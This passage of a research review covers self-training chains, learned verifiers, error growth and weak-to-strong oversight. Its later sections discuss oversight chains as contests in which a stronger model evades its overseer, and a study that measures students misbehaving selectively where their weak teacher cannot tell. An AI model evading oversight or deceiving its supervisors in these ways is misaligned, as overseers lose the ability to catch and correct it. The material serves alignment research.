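The results fit the theory. The models that scored lowest on GSM8K didn't improve on it, and the one that could already solve almost all the easy exercises got slightly worse. The GSM8K scores are low partly because the models were told to give only a final number, with no steps, so the results may be weak evidence about models that reason at length.

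But the number of accepted answers can't be the whole explanation. Each round had 2,400 questions on GSM8K and 400 on the easy exercises. Judging by its starting accuracies, the smallest Llama model would have had about 71 accepted answers in its first GSM8K round, which added 0.6 points, and about 76 in its first round of exercises, which added 16.3. The 3-billion-parameter Llama shows the same contrast, with about 150 accepted answers in each case. Since the amounts of data were so similar, the kind of problem must have mattered a great deal. Perhaps a few correct answers can teach a model the form of a simple exercise, but not how to do several calculations without writing them down.

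Tests on a single model, with everything else held the same, give cleaner evidence that more accepted answers help. Qwen3-8B started at 27.5% on GSM8K. It fell to 23.5% with 600 questions per round, but rose to 28.1% with 1,200 and 30.7% with 2,400. With 2,400 questions and up to 16 attempts at each, it reached 32.9%.

### When easy-to-hard order helps

Liu and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing the same number of questions. The curriculum uses the easiest level in the first round, the next level in the second, and so on. The baseline draws equally from every level in every round. The final test is the same for both models and covers all levels.

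Here the gap between neighbouring levels is the ratio of the model's accuracies on them. If the levels are almost equally hard, the curriculum is nearly the same as the mixture and can't gain much over it. If the gap is too large, the model passes few of the next level's questions and runs short of training data. The curriculum has a better guarantee than the mixture when the gaps are moderate and fairly predictable, each round has enough questions, and the model starts out performing well enough on the mixture. The advantage disappears below a critical number of questions.

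This compares lower bounds, so a model guaranteed at least 50% could still outperform one guaranteed at least 60%. The theory also assumes that the order of difficulty never changes during training. A model that does well on the hardest level must then do at least as well on the easier ones, which rules out forgetting easy problems while practising hard ones.

In the shortest-path task, the curriculum's advantage was usually largest when accuracy on the easiest level was about 1.15 to 1.4 times accuracy on the next. At those ratios, a model that solved 60% of the easiest problems would solve roughly 42 to 52% of the problems at the next level. For models that started between 35% and 55% accuracy, the curriculum mostly began to show an advantage at 2,000 to 3,000 questions per round.

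DeepMind Mathematics has easy, medium and hard versions of each exercise. The researchers also used it to try schedules between an even mixture and strict stages. The table shows the difference in final accuracy from the even mixture, in percentage points, for five of the ten exercise types they report.

| Exercise | Best partly staged schedule | Strict stages |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of additions and subtractions | +17.1 | +10.6 |
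| Chains of multiplications and divisions | +12.3 | +10.5 |
| Lowest common multiple | +1.0 | +2.7 |
| Nearest whole-number root | +2.5 | −6.6 |
| Place value | +0.3 | −3.1 |

A partly staged schedule was best for nine of the ten types, while strict stages beat the even mixture on only six. In the schedule that gained 17.1 points, about 87% of each round's questions came from that round's level and about 7% from each of the other two. Lee and colleagues' arithmetic network also kept training on easier problems as the numbers grew longer.

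These gains probably overstate the curriculum's benefit somewhat. The researchers left out exercises whose levels barely differed in difficulty or whose results hardly changed with the schedule. Picking the best of several schedules after seeing the scores also favours lucky results, and several of the smaller gains are within the margin of error. The two largest gains are too big to be luck. Both come from exercises with chains of operations, where a hard problem plausibly requires the same skills as an easier one.

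### When the verifier has learned only from easy problems

In those experiments, the researchers could check the hard problems because they had the answers. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* tested what happens without the answers. It trained an evaluator to judge each step of a solution. The evaluator's training used only problems at levels 1 to 3. The paper then used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on all five levels, and the model's reward on levels 4 and 5 came entirely from the evaluator.

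| How the model trained | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| On worked solutions to easy problems | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| Then reinforcement learning on easy problems with known answers | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| Or reinforcement learning on all levels, with the evaluator | 53.8% | 16.0% |

The overall score of 34.0% was slightly above the previous best of 33.0%, from a model trained on every level with known answers. This was encouraging in 2024, but nearly all of the improvement was on easy problems. On the 262 hard problems (levels 4 and 5), the score rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, a gain of three problems. With a different set of worked solutions, the gain was seven. Another training method, iterative DPO, fell to 10.7% on the hard problems when they were included in training.

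The evaluator was more useful for choosing among finished solutions. Using it to weight the votes of many attempts gave higher accuracy than a plain majority vote, with a larger gain on harder problems. Similarly, in programming, when an evaluator trained on introductory problems picked the best of 16 programs from a 34-billion-parameter model, the share of fully correct programs on harder, interview-style problems rose from 3.3% to 10.7%. An evaluator can evidently pick out good solutions to hard problems even when using it as a reward teaches the model few new ones.

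Later tests found that such step-by-step evaluators get worse as problems get harder. *ProcessBench* (2024) showed this by testing whether models could identify the first error in a mathematical solution. In *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025), an evaluator trained on human labels of solutions to competition problems scored 68.2 on grade-school problems and 62.6 on competition problems like those in its training data, but 50.7 and 44.3 on two Olympiad-level sets. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model, fell only from 93.2 to 82.4 over the same range. Stronger reasoning seems to help a verifier stay reliable on harder problems.

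Some evidence points the other way. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter evaluator trained only on competition problems beat another evaluator of similar size on both Olympiad-level sets. However, beating another small evaluator doesn't show that its judgments are accurate enough to train on.

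*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model can, in principle, learn to tell right answers from wrong ones without becoming able to produce the right ones efficiently. Its test case is a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point in a network exactly once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be extremely hard to find.

Language models often check an answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found this when they had 15 models judge each other's work without an answer key. On hard problems, 39.1% of rejections of correct answers involved a mistake in the verifier's own solution. Bigger verifiers didn't help much on hard problems. In mathematics, their accuracy on such problems levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

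Wrong answers were also harder to catch when a stronger model wrote them. One 72-billion-parameter verifier caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong ones tended to build a consistent argument on an early mistake. A learned verifier that works in the first round of a bootstrapping scheme may therefore miss most of the errors a few rounds later, unless it improves too.

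### Training the verifier along with the model

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the verifier as the proof generator improved. Their system writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language, which a formal proof checker can't check.

1. Mathematicians graded a sample of model-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a verifier learned to predict the grades and explain what was wrong.
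2. A second verifier learned to judge whether the errors reported by the first one were real. This kept the first verifier from earning full reward by guessing the right grade and inventing the errors.
3. The proof-writing model trained with the verifier's grade as its reward.
4. The improved model wrote proofs that were harder to judge. The verifier examined each one many times, and the second verifier checked any errors it reported. A proof with confirmed errors got a low grade, one with no confirmed errors got full marks, and the researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.
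5. The verifier trained on these new grades, and the cycle continued.

In the last two rounds, the automatic grades completely replaced human ones, and in spot checks they agreed well with expert judgment. With a lot of computing power at test time, the final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Human experts assessed its proofs.

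This is much better evidence that a learned verifier can support progress on hard tasks than three extra competition problems are. But the first human grades already covered Olympiad-style proofs, and experts were available throughout, so it isn't quite the easy-to-hard case. The competition scores also describe the finished system, so they don't show how much the automatically graded proofs contributed. The procedure depends on it being easier to confirm a reported error than to find one. A flawed proof gets full marks if the verifier misses the error in every attempt.

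### Exact verifiers with problems the model writes

An exact verifier avoids this problem on tasks that a computer can check. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model write programming puzzles and then solve them. The model might have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples.

Python runs each proposed program and rejects it if it crashes, uses certain unsafe packages or gives different results when run twice. It also computes the correct output, so no person has to supply an answer. The model gets no reward for writing a puzzle it always solves or never solves. Otherwise, its reward is 1 minus its success rate, so it gets 0.875 for a puzzle it solves in one attempt out of eight. This pushes the model to write puzzles it can only just solve.

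Unlike R-Zero's majority votes, Python's answer is equally reliable whether the model solves a puzzle once in eight attempts or every time.

This training raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen programming model from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests. The average of the two was 50.4%, compared with 48.6% for the best similar model trained on problems selected by people. Larger models gained more, with improvements of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

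The mathematics gain is striking because the model had practised only on code, but much of it may have come from knowledge the model already had. Qwen's standard instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.0% on the same mathematics tests without any of this training. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained only 3.2 points overall, compared with 4.5 from training on human-written problems.

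It is also hard to tell how much harder the puzzles became. The success rate measures difficulty only for the current model, which keeps changing. *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (2026) points out that different stages of training therefore can't be compared on one scale. It notes the same problem in STP, a 2025 theorem prover that rewards a model for proposing conjectures it can prove only occasionally. STP uses a formal verifier to check every proof. The 2026 paper's own method generates optimization problems and measures their difficulty by how much work a fixed solver needs.

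A model can also write the code that checks answers. In *ReSyn* (2026), a language model wrote either answers to new problems or code to check answers, and a second model trained on the result. Training with code checks raised accuracy on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 65.9% to about 75%, compared with about 69% for model-written answers. A model can write a check without solving the problem, so it can set problems that it can't solve. But even if the code runs exactly as written, it doesn't help if the model wrote the wrong check.

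## How do errors grow or shrink along the chain, and how many steps should it have?

Errors grow along a chain when each student copies or spreads most of its teacher's mistakes, and they level off when it corrects enough of them. Most of the theory favours a small number of steps, because each step adds some error or risk of its own. A simple recursion shows how much depends on the copying:

next error = *a* × current error + *b*

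Here *a* is how much error the student ends up with for each unit of its teacher's error. It can exceed 1, because a wrong label can also spoil the student's answers to other questions. The term *b* is the error a step would add even with a perfect teacher. Suppose the first model is wrong 1% of the time.

| *a* | *b* | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5% | 7.6% | 58% |
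| 1 | 1% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

In the last row, the error settles at *b*/(1 − *a*), which is 2%, however long the chain continues. If the first model were much worse, with an error of 20%, the error would also fall to about 2% in ten rounds. If *a* is above 1, even a tiny first error eventually grows until it dominates. A good filter should lower both *a* and *b*, which may be why the chess chain of Uzunoğlu and colleagues gained so much more with a filter than without one. It is harder to say what else determines *a* and *b*, and the most developed theory comes from a related problem.

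### Gradual self-training

Gradual domain adaptation resembles the difficulty ladder, except that the data change slowly over time instead of getting harder, and only the oldest examples have labels. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) trained a model to classify portraits of American high-school seniors by gender. They gave it labels for photos from 1905 to 1935 and tested it on photos from 1969 to 1973. For the years in between, the model labelled each successive batch of photos and retrained on its own labels.

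They repeated the experiment on handwritten digits, with labels for nearly upright images and a test on images rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. The table gives the percent accuracy on the final images.

| How the model adapted | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| Self-training on the final images only | 33.0 | 76.9 |
| Self-training on all unlabelled images at once | 38.0 | 78.9 |
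| Self-training in order, batch by batch | 87.9 | 83.8 |

The intermediate images did little for the digits when the model saw them all at once. Their order made most of the difference.

Kumar and colleagues also proved a limit on how much worse the model can get in one step. It applies to linear classifiers with two classes, and to a loss that counts wrong answers in full and correct answers close to the decision boundary in part:

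new loss ≤ 2/(1 − *ρR*) × old loss + *α** + sampling error

Here *ρ* is the furthest any example moves in one step, and 1/*R* is the margin, the distance that training tries to keep between the examples and the boundary. The term *α** is the lowest loss any such classifier could achieve on the new data. So *a* is 2/(1 − *ρR*), and the other two terms make up *b*.

When the data shift, only examples near the boundary can cross it, and the old model's loss limits how many of those there are. This caps the share of wrong pseudo-labels. The 2 in the formula is there because the new model may copy all the wrong labels and, in the worst case, also misclassify an equal number of correctly labelled examples. Training can't rule this out, because the ideal classifier would disagree with just as many pseudo-labels.

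The bound therefore at least doubles at every step, even when the shifts are tiny. If each example moves by a tenth of the margin, *a* is about 2.2, and a loss of 1% could pass 100% by the sixth step, when the bound no longer guarantees anything.

Kumar and colleagues give an example in which the error does grow exponentially. All the data lie on a line, and the model labels everything right of zero positive. At first it is wrong on 1% of the examples, which are positive but sit just left of zero. Another batch of positive examples, half as large, then drifts in two steps from 1 to 0.5 to −0.1. At 0.5 the model still labels the batch correctly, so training doesn't move its boundary. Once the batch has crossed zero, the model labels it negative and trains on those labels. The next batch is twice as large, and the one after that doubles again. The error rises from 1% to 1.5%, 2.5% and 4.5%,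 reaching 32.5% after twelve steps and 50% after fourteen. A boundary at −5 would have classified every example correctly throughout.

### Why a much slower bound can also be true

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, obtained a far less alarming result for the same method:

final error ≤ starting error + O(*T*Δ + *T*/√*n*) + a term that shrinks as the total data grow

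There are *T* steps with *n* unlabelled examples each, and Δ is the average distance between the data at one step and the data at the next. The product *T*Δ is the length of the path from the first data to the last. The starting error is no longer multiplied, so *a* is effectively 1.

This is consistent with the example on the line because the two papers measure distance differently. Kumar and colleagues limit how far any single data point may move. In their example no point moves more than 0.6 in one step, so all the steps count as small. Wang and colleagues allow several distances, the simplest of which averages the movement over all points. By that measure the steps in the example keep getting longer, because the share of points that move keeps doubling. Each newly misclassified point has moved 1.1 units in total, so the added error is the path length divided by 1.1. The error therefore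 grows exponentially with the number of steps and in proportion to the path length, so both theorems hold.

The slower-growing bound is also weaker than it looks. The proof in *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) shows that an additive bound of this kind holds for any fixed classifier, including one that never retrains. It limits how much a shift can increase the error, but doesn't show that self-training reverses any of that increase. By contrast, the bound by Kumar and colleagues stays at zero however far the data move, provided that the first model makes no errors, a perfect classifier with the required margin exists at every step, and unlabelled data are unlimited. Under the same conditions, the additive bound still grows with the length of the path.

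A step can also be too large even when the average distance is small. In another digit experiment, Kumar and colleagues kept each intermediate image at either its original or its final angle, and raised the share at the final angle by 5 percentage points at a time. The average movement along this path is no greater than with gradual rotation, but each image that changes turns by about 55 degrees at once. Accuracy reached only 33.5%, compared with 33.0% for direct self-training. If this carries over to rising difficulty, it should be better to make every problem slightly harder than to add a few very hard problems to an otherwise easy set.

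Two other results by Kumar and colleagues show how much *a* depends on the data. If the data don't shift at all, repeated self-training can still add error, but only in proportion to the number of rounds. If each class forms a round, bell-shaped cloud, the first classifier is close to the best one, and the clouds move slowly enough, then self-training on unlimited data recovers the best classifier at every step. Past errors then vanish, making *a* zero, because the unlabelled data are enough to locate the two clouds.

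The training method also matters. Without regularization (techniques that stop a network from fitting its training data too closely), accuracy on the rotated digits fell from 83.8% to 45.8% in a separate set of runs. It fell about as far when the pseudo-labels were probabilities instead of definite answers. In both cases, training does little to change the model, because its predictions already match its own labels. Even with ten times as many images, the unregularized model reached only 55%, compared with 87% for the regularized one.

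### What sets off an avalanche

Lee and colleagues measured how errors spread when a language model trains on its own answers to reverse addition problems. They compared the accuracy of the model's labels for *n*-digit sums with its accuracy on sums one digit longer after it had trained on those labels. In failed runs, accuracy was usually lower on the longer sums, and these losses accumulated into an error avalanche.

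To find out how much error it takes, Lee and colleagues added wrong labels on purpose. They first looked at the mistakes the model makes naturally. Most wrong digits were off by one, and most errors came near the end of the answer. They then corrupted labels in four ways:

- replacing the answer with a random number of the same length
- changing the last three digits by one
- deleting one to three of the last digits
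- changing digits and then deleting some

They did this after round 5 or round 20 of a run and let it continue for five more rounds. Enough noise of any kind made accuracy collapse. Errors that resembled the model's own did more harm than random numbers, probably because a network can learn a rule like "leave off the last digit" and apply it to new sums, while random numbers have no pattern it can reuse. Wilson, Huang and Huang found much the same with rewards, where only random errors cancelled out.

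The model tolerated more noise after round 20 than after round 5. Its safe range had also grown by then, so one bad batch may have been less likely to make it unlearn the method.

The model also memorized its mistakes. When Lee and colleagues retested it on 19-digit sums that it had labelled wrongly, its accuracy on them fell over the following rounds. But it often still solved longer sums correctly, apparently treating the wrong examples as exceptions, so mistakes that stay in the training data don't necessarily spread.

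Training on more model-labeled data can lower accuracy. Lee and colleagues trained ten networks on sums of up to 10 digits and had each label between 10,000 and 1 million 11-digit sums. All the networks saw the same number of 11-digit examples in training, so the smaller sets were repeated more often. For networks that started below 98% accuracy on 11-digit sums, larger sets led to lower accuracy on both 11 and 12 digits. A thousand different wrong answers seem to do more damage than a hundred wrong answers shown ten times each. For the better networks, set size had no clear effect.

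These results don't fit a recursion with a constant *a*. They look more like a threshold, below which errors fade and above which they feed on themselves. One made-up rule that behaves this way, with errors written as fractions, is

next error = 0.005 + 10 × (current error)²

A model that starts with an error of 9% falls below 0.6% within eight rounds. One that starts at 10% gets steadily worse, reaches 39% in the fifth round and then gets everything wrong. The threshold is about 9.5%. Near such a threshold, a small improvement in the labels could decide whether a chain works, and a run that is about to fail may look almost the same as one that is about to succeed.

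### Collapse without a single wrong label

A chain can also fail when its filter is perfect. Ng and Dodgson (2026), in *Success Can Still Fail*, had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen programming model clean up files on a computer. An attempt counted as a success if it removed at least 5% of the disposable files, kept the protected ones and left the system usable. In each round, they started from the same base model and trained a new set of added weights on successful attempts from up to three recent rounds, plus 500 fixed examples.

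With ordinary fine-tuning, all three runs stopped between rounds 6 and 8 because the models no longer produced enough successes to train on. ASFT, a different training objective, completed all ten rounds in every run and ended with 92.3% success. It puts less weight on words to which the model assigns low probability, and it penalizes drift from the base model. At round 6, ASFT averaged 61.5%, compared with 22.2% for the reweighting alone and 3.0% for the penalty alone.

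The weak models had still collected useful data. Ng and Dodgson trained new models with ASFT on the data from the reweighting runs at round 6, and these reached a success rate of 66.8%, three times that of the models trained on the same data without the penalty. So *a* depends on how the student learns from the labels as well as on their quality.

Ng and Dodgson also give a condition under which two versions of such a loop, started from different data, end up with the same data. For an idealized loop, it is enough that

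(1 − *r*) × (sensitivity of the model to its data) × (sensitivity of the new data to the model) < 1

where *r* is the share of fixed examples in the training mix. If the two sensitivities multiply to 1.5, differences could grow by half with each full turnover of the data. Making half of the mix fixed examples would bring the product down to 0.75, and differences would shrink. This is one reason to keep the original ground-truth labels in every round, as Lee and colleagues did.

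The condition concerns only differences between datasets, though, so a loop can meet it and still converge on data that train a bad model. The condition also isn't necessary for success. In the experiments, runs that switched to ASFT at round 3 reached 85.5% at round 9, close to the 85.8% for runs that had used it from the start, although their data had grown further apart.

### A loop that provably doesn't accumulate errors

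In one setting, the labels stay good as the difficulty rises. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* studies a task in which a model applies a list of operations to a starting value and writes down each result. The harder version uses every way of rearranging a small set of values, and the difficulty is the length of the list. The model is a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, but with only one layer.

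1. The model learns to apply a single operation, using ground-truth labels.
2. It learns to find the right operation in a list of two, again with ground-truth labels. It can then also handle lists of four.
3. It labels lists of four itself and trains on those labels, after which it can handle lists of eight.
4. It keeps doubling the length until it reaches the longest list that the setting allows.

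After only eight rounds of training on its own labels, the model can handle lists of 1,024 operations. The proof guarantees near-perfect accuracy at every stage, and the error doesn't build up from one stage to the next.

Attention, the part of the network that picks out the relevant items in its input, limits how large each step can be. A longer list contains more irrelevant items, which dilute the model's attention. After each stage, attention is focused enough to work on lists twice as long, but the proof doesn't extend to much longer ones. Training on the lists that are twice as long then restores the focus.

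The errors don't accumulate because each label is the single answer to which the model gives the highest probability. A model that gives the right answer 90% probability produces the same label as one that gives it 99.9%, so the lower confidence isn't passed on to the next round. As long as the right answer remains the most probable, *a* is close to zero. If a wrong answer were the most probable, even by a little, the label would be wrong.

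The result depends on a favourable task. A list of 1,024 operations requires the same skills as a list of two, except that the model must find the right item among more distractions. The model learned the operations from correct labels, and the weights it learned for them then stayed fixed. In the proof, only part of the attention mechanism learns. Hard mathematics problems often need ideas that easier ones don't, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

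### How much forgetting a curriculum can survive

A curriculum can also stop growing if the model forgets old problems as fast as it learns new ones. *Can Self-Play Keep Improving Itself?* (Jiang, 2026) analyses this for systems that write their own problems and check the answers with a verifier. The analysis represents problems as points in a network, with lines joining similar ones. The curriculum proposes new problems close to those the model is currently practising. After each round, the model must do well on all but a share *ε* of its current practice problems, and it may forget everything else.

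In Jiang's main example, the network is a tree whose branches run for *L* steps before each splits in two. A curriculum that remembers which problem it came from can always move outwards. Every *L* rounds, the number of problems at the edge doubles, while in the worst case the share that survives is (1 − *ε*)^*L*. The set of solved problems keeps growing if

2(1 − *ε*)^*L* > 1

For *L* = 10, this allows an error of up to 6.7% per round. A curriculum without that memory moves back and forth along the branches, and it can stall at any error above 0.17% if the model forgets in the most damaging way. The gap widens as the branches get longer. For long enough branches, Jiang proves a similar limit for a large class of curricula that choose problems only by how often the model solves them, including simplified versions of R-Zero and Absolute Zero.

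Real models don't forget in the most damaging way possible, so these percentages aren't forecasts, but they suggest that an easily kept record of where each problem came from could make a curriculum much more robust. Mixing in old problems also helps, but only if the curriculum keeps a consistent direction. If half the practice comes from earlier rounds, the curriculum with memory can tolerate an error of at least 50%, while the wandering one can still stall at a very low error.

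### What one weak-to-strong step can gain

A step up the strength ladder can also reduce the error. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) calculates the reduction for a simple network whose first layer is random and fixed, so only the second layer learns. A model's strength is its number of neurons. The teacher learns from ground truth as well as its size allows, and a student of unlimited size then trains on the teacher's answers.

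They measure squared error on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. On that scale, the student can't do better than the square of the teacher's error:

student error ≥ (teacher error)²

A teacher with an error of 0.1 can therefore produce a student with an error of 0.01 at best. Oliveira and Paquette show that students can reach this limit, up to a constant factor, when the target is a single pure pattern. That part of the result assumes that a simplified formula describes the real network, an assumption their simulations support.

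The student's improvement over the teacher depends on stopping training at the right time. The student learns the broad pattern in the teacher's answers before it learns the teacher's mistakes. If training continues indefinitely, the student reproduces the teacher exactly and doesn't improve on it. The best stopping time depends on the target, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. When the target mixes several patterns, each may need a different stopping time, and the improvement can be smaller.

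Oliveira and Paquette study only one step, and their theorem doesn't support extending the rule to a chain, where squaring the error at every step would reduce it from 0.3 to 0.09, then 0.008, then 0.00007. Their teacher's errors come entirely from its limited size, whereas a teacher in the middle of a chain also has errors that it learned from its own teacher. Their student is already unlimited in size, so there is no stronger model left for it to teach. A chain of finite models might still gain something at each step, but nobody has shown how the gains would combine.

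### How many steps?

In gradual self-training, the best number of steps is a compromise, because each additional step adds error from imperfect pseudo-labels but also brings another batch of unlabelled data to learn from (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Gradual Domain Adaptation*). On four datasets, Wang and colleagues found that the final error first fell and then rose as they added steps. He and colleagues found a best number of steps even when they generated the intermediate data artificially.

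Wang and colleagues also derive a formula for the best number. If the distance from the first data to the last is *D* and the largest acceptable average step is Δ, the best number is the larger of

*D*/Δ and (1/(1 + Δ√*n*))^(2/3)

up to constants and logarithms. Leaving those out, the second expression is always below 1, so the formula amounts to taking the fewest steps that keep the average step acceptable. A later bound for data in the form of networks, from *Pave Your Own Path* (2025), points the same way, because it adds a fixed allowance for every adaptation to a term for the length of the path. Neither formula helps with finding the largest acceptable step, which is the same problem as finding the safe range in Lee and colleagues' schedules.

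Engels and colleagues asked the same question about nested scalable oversight. They treat each step as a contest between the trusted model and the stronger one it oversees, and use Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. The overseer succeeds with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400))

where *E*_G is the overseer's rating at oversight and *E*_H is the other model's rating at evading it. With equal ratings, the overseer succeeds half the time. A lead of 400 points gives it odds of ten to one.

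Suppose the final model is 400 points more capable in general than the first overseer, but only as good at evading oversight as that overseer is at providing it. Engels and colleagues would call this a general gap of 400 and a domain gap of 0. If each point of general capability adds one point to both skills (equal slopes) and the chain has *n* equal steps, each overseer's oversight skill exceeds the next model's evasion skill by 400 − 400/*n* points. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the chain succeeds with probability *pⁿ*, because every step has to succeed.

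| Steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 267 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 300 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 360 | 0.89 | 0.31 |

Two steps are best, though only modestly better than one. Smaller steps make each contest easier for the overseer, but its lead never reaches 400 points, so its chance of winning any one step stays below 91%. Beyond two steps, the added risk of failure outweighs the benefit of easier contests.

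The chain helps only because the overseer has the advantage in this contest and would beat an equally capable model ten times out of eleven. If equally capable models were evenly matched, a single step across the same general gap would succeed 9% of the time and two steps only 6%. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is always best when equally capable models are evenly matched and the slopes are equal. When the overseer has a strong advantage, the best number of steps grows in proportion to the general gap, from about 2.3 for 400 points to 11.5 for 2,000, though in practice it must be a nearby whole number. So before splitting a large gap into steps, a developer would want to know whether overseeing an equally capable model is easy.

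Engels and colleagues estimated the ratings from four simulated oversight games between language models. With the best number of steps and a general gap of 400 points, the estimated success rates ranged from about 9% to 52%, and they generally fell as the gap grew. The highest rate came from a debate game in which a judge who guesses is right half the time, so it is only slightly better than chance.

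These figures extrapolate from single steps because nobody ran a whole chain, and multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps are independent. In the two-step example, if each step succeeds 76% of the time, the chance that both succeed is between 52% and 76%, depending on how the outcomes are related. For four steps the range is 40% to 85%. If failures tend to occur together, a long chain would succeed more often than the table suggests, but later steps could also succeed less often if an earlier overseer misses a subtle flaw in the model that takes over its role. A student can sometimes correct its teacher's wrong answers, as in the cases where *a* is below 1. The product rule allows for no such recovery, because a model that evades its overseer becomes the trusted overseer in the next step.

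## Does a chain pass on what the first overseer wanted?

Nobody has shown that a chain passes on what the first overseer wanted. Almost every experiment on chains measures accuracy on questions with known answers, and a model can answer those well without sharing its overseer's aims. The few experiments that look at something besides accuracy give mixed evidence. Some traits pass easily from teacher to student, even when nobody intends it. But when a student also trains for a second, conflicting goal, many of its new mistakes are ones its teacher can't catch.

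### The argument by induction

The hope for chains in alignment resembles a proof by induction, which shows that a claim is true at the start and that every step keeps it true.

1. The first model is trustworthy, meaning that it does what its human overseers want even where they can't check.
2. Whenever a trustworthy model supervises the training of a slightly stronger one, the stronger one is trustworthy too.

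If both claims hold, every model in the chain is trustworthy, even if people could never have supervised the last one directly.

The second claim is very demanding. A perfectly honest model could still be a poor overseer, because it may not notice subtle faults in a stronger student's work. The claim also has to hold between models too capable for people to assess, and an experiment tests only the steps it includes. Even if the claim holds at nearly every step, the chain can still fail, because small risks compound along it, as in the oversight games of Engels and colleagues.

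OpenAI's plan for an automated alignment researcher, which Burns and colleagues adopt, has this form, with the researcher as the first model. Even that model would probably be superhuman in some important ways, so aligning it would already require a weak-to-strong step. Developers would test it by trying to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and by studying its internal workings (interpretability research).

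The plan needs several further assumptions, which Burns and colleagues list and don't regard as safe by default. One is that pretrained models won't have long-term goals and so will have no reason to feign good behaviour. Another is that a concept such as honesty is natural enough to the model for weak supervision to elicit it. A third is that moderately superhuman models can finish the work, so weak supervision might only have to cross a gap of about ten thousandfold in effective training compute, compared with about ten millionfold in their experiments.

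In this plan, the labels pass on a judgment, such as whether some code is safe to run or whether a statement is true. Developers could use that judgment as a reward when training other models, so its accuracy matters for alignment. But a model that recognizes unsafe code won't necessarily avoid writing it. Burns and colleagues also didn't test whether such judgments stay accurate once another model has been trained extensively to satisfy them. Their closest task was reward modelling, where a chain didn't improve results.

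The pirate experiment by Somerstep and colleagues is some evidence that a chain can pass on more than accuracy. The pirate style survived both steps of the chain, though many of the facts didn't. However, pirate talk is visible in every training example, whereas a model's aims may affect its behavior only in rare situations.

A chain that worked perfectly would also preserve the first overseer's mistakes. OpenAI wrote its current behavioural guidelines to apply up to three months ahead, and Anthropic expects its own to change in important ways. Yet Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for today's models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones.

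### Mistakes that the teacher can't catch

*Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a strong student misbehaves selectively where its weak teacher can't tell. The task was to pick the more harmless of two chatbot responses. The teacher learned from 4,000 pairs with ground-truth labels and then labelled another 4,000 for the student.

Some students also had a second goal that conflicted with harmlessness. In one version, training rewarded the student for harmful choices whenever it made them. In a more realistic version, it also learned from 4,000 examples that favoured helpful responses. A new mistake is a test case that the student gets right when it trains only for harmlessness and wrong when it has the second goal as well. The researchers then computed

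deception score = new mistakes that the strong model knows about and the weak one doesn't / all new mistakes

The weak model is the teacher, and the strong model is a copy of the student trained on ground-truth labels. A case is in a model's blind spot if the model gives the correct answer a probability below 75%. If the second goal causes 200 new mistakes and 60 of them are in the teacher's blind spot but not the strong model's, the score is 60/200, or 0.3.

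In these experiments, every score was about 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially with the smallest teacher. Scores rose as the student got stronger or the teacher got weaker. The same pattern appeared when students saw only which response the teacher preferred, without its probabilities.

Yang and colleagues then tried a chain in this second setting, with the helpfulness goal. The final student was always Mistral-7B, and they tested every available intermediate model between it and each weak teacher. The deception score was consistently lower with an intermediate model than without one, and the student's accuracy on harmlessness improved. They still measured the score against the weak teacher's blind spot, so the drop doesn't come from using a more knowledgeable model for the measurement. They suggest that the intermediate model could correctly label some cases that the weak teacher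 couldn't. But they describe the benefit as limited, and they ran each experiment only once.

The conflicting goal also appeared only in the last step, so the intermediate model had never trained on it. The experiment therefore shows that a better teacher helps, but not what happens when every model in the chain is trained on the conflicting goal and a compromised student becomes the next teacher.

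The score measures the share of new mistakes that the teacher couldn't catch, not their number. If it fell from 0.4 to 0.3 while the new mistakes doubled from 100 to 200, the number the teacher couldn't catch would rise from 40 to 60. Mistakes scattered at random would sometimes fall in the teacher's blind spot, so a score above zero isn't surprising in itself. But with one of the teachers, Yang and colleagues found that the score grew faster than the blind spot as students got stronger, so random scatter can't explain the whole pattern.

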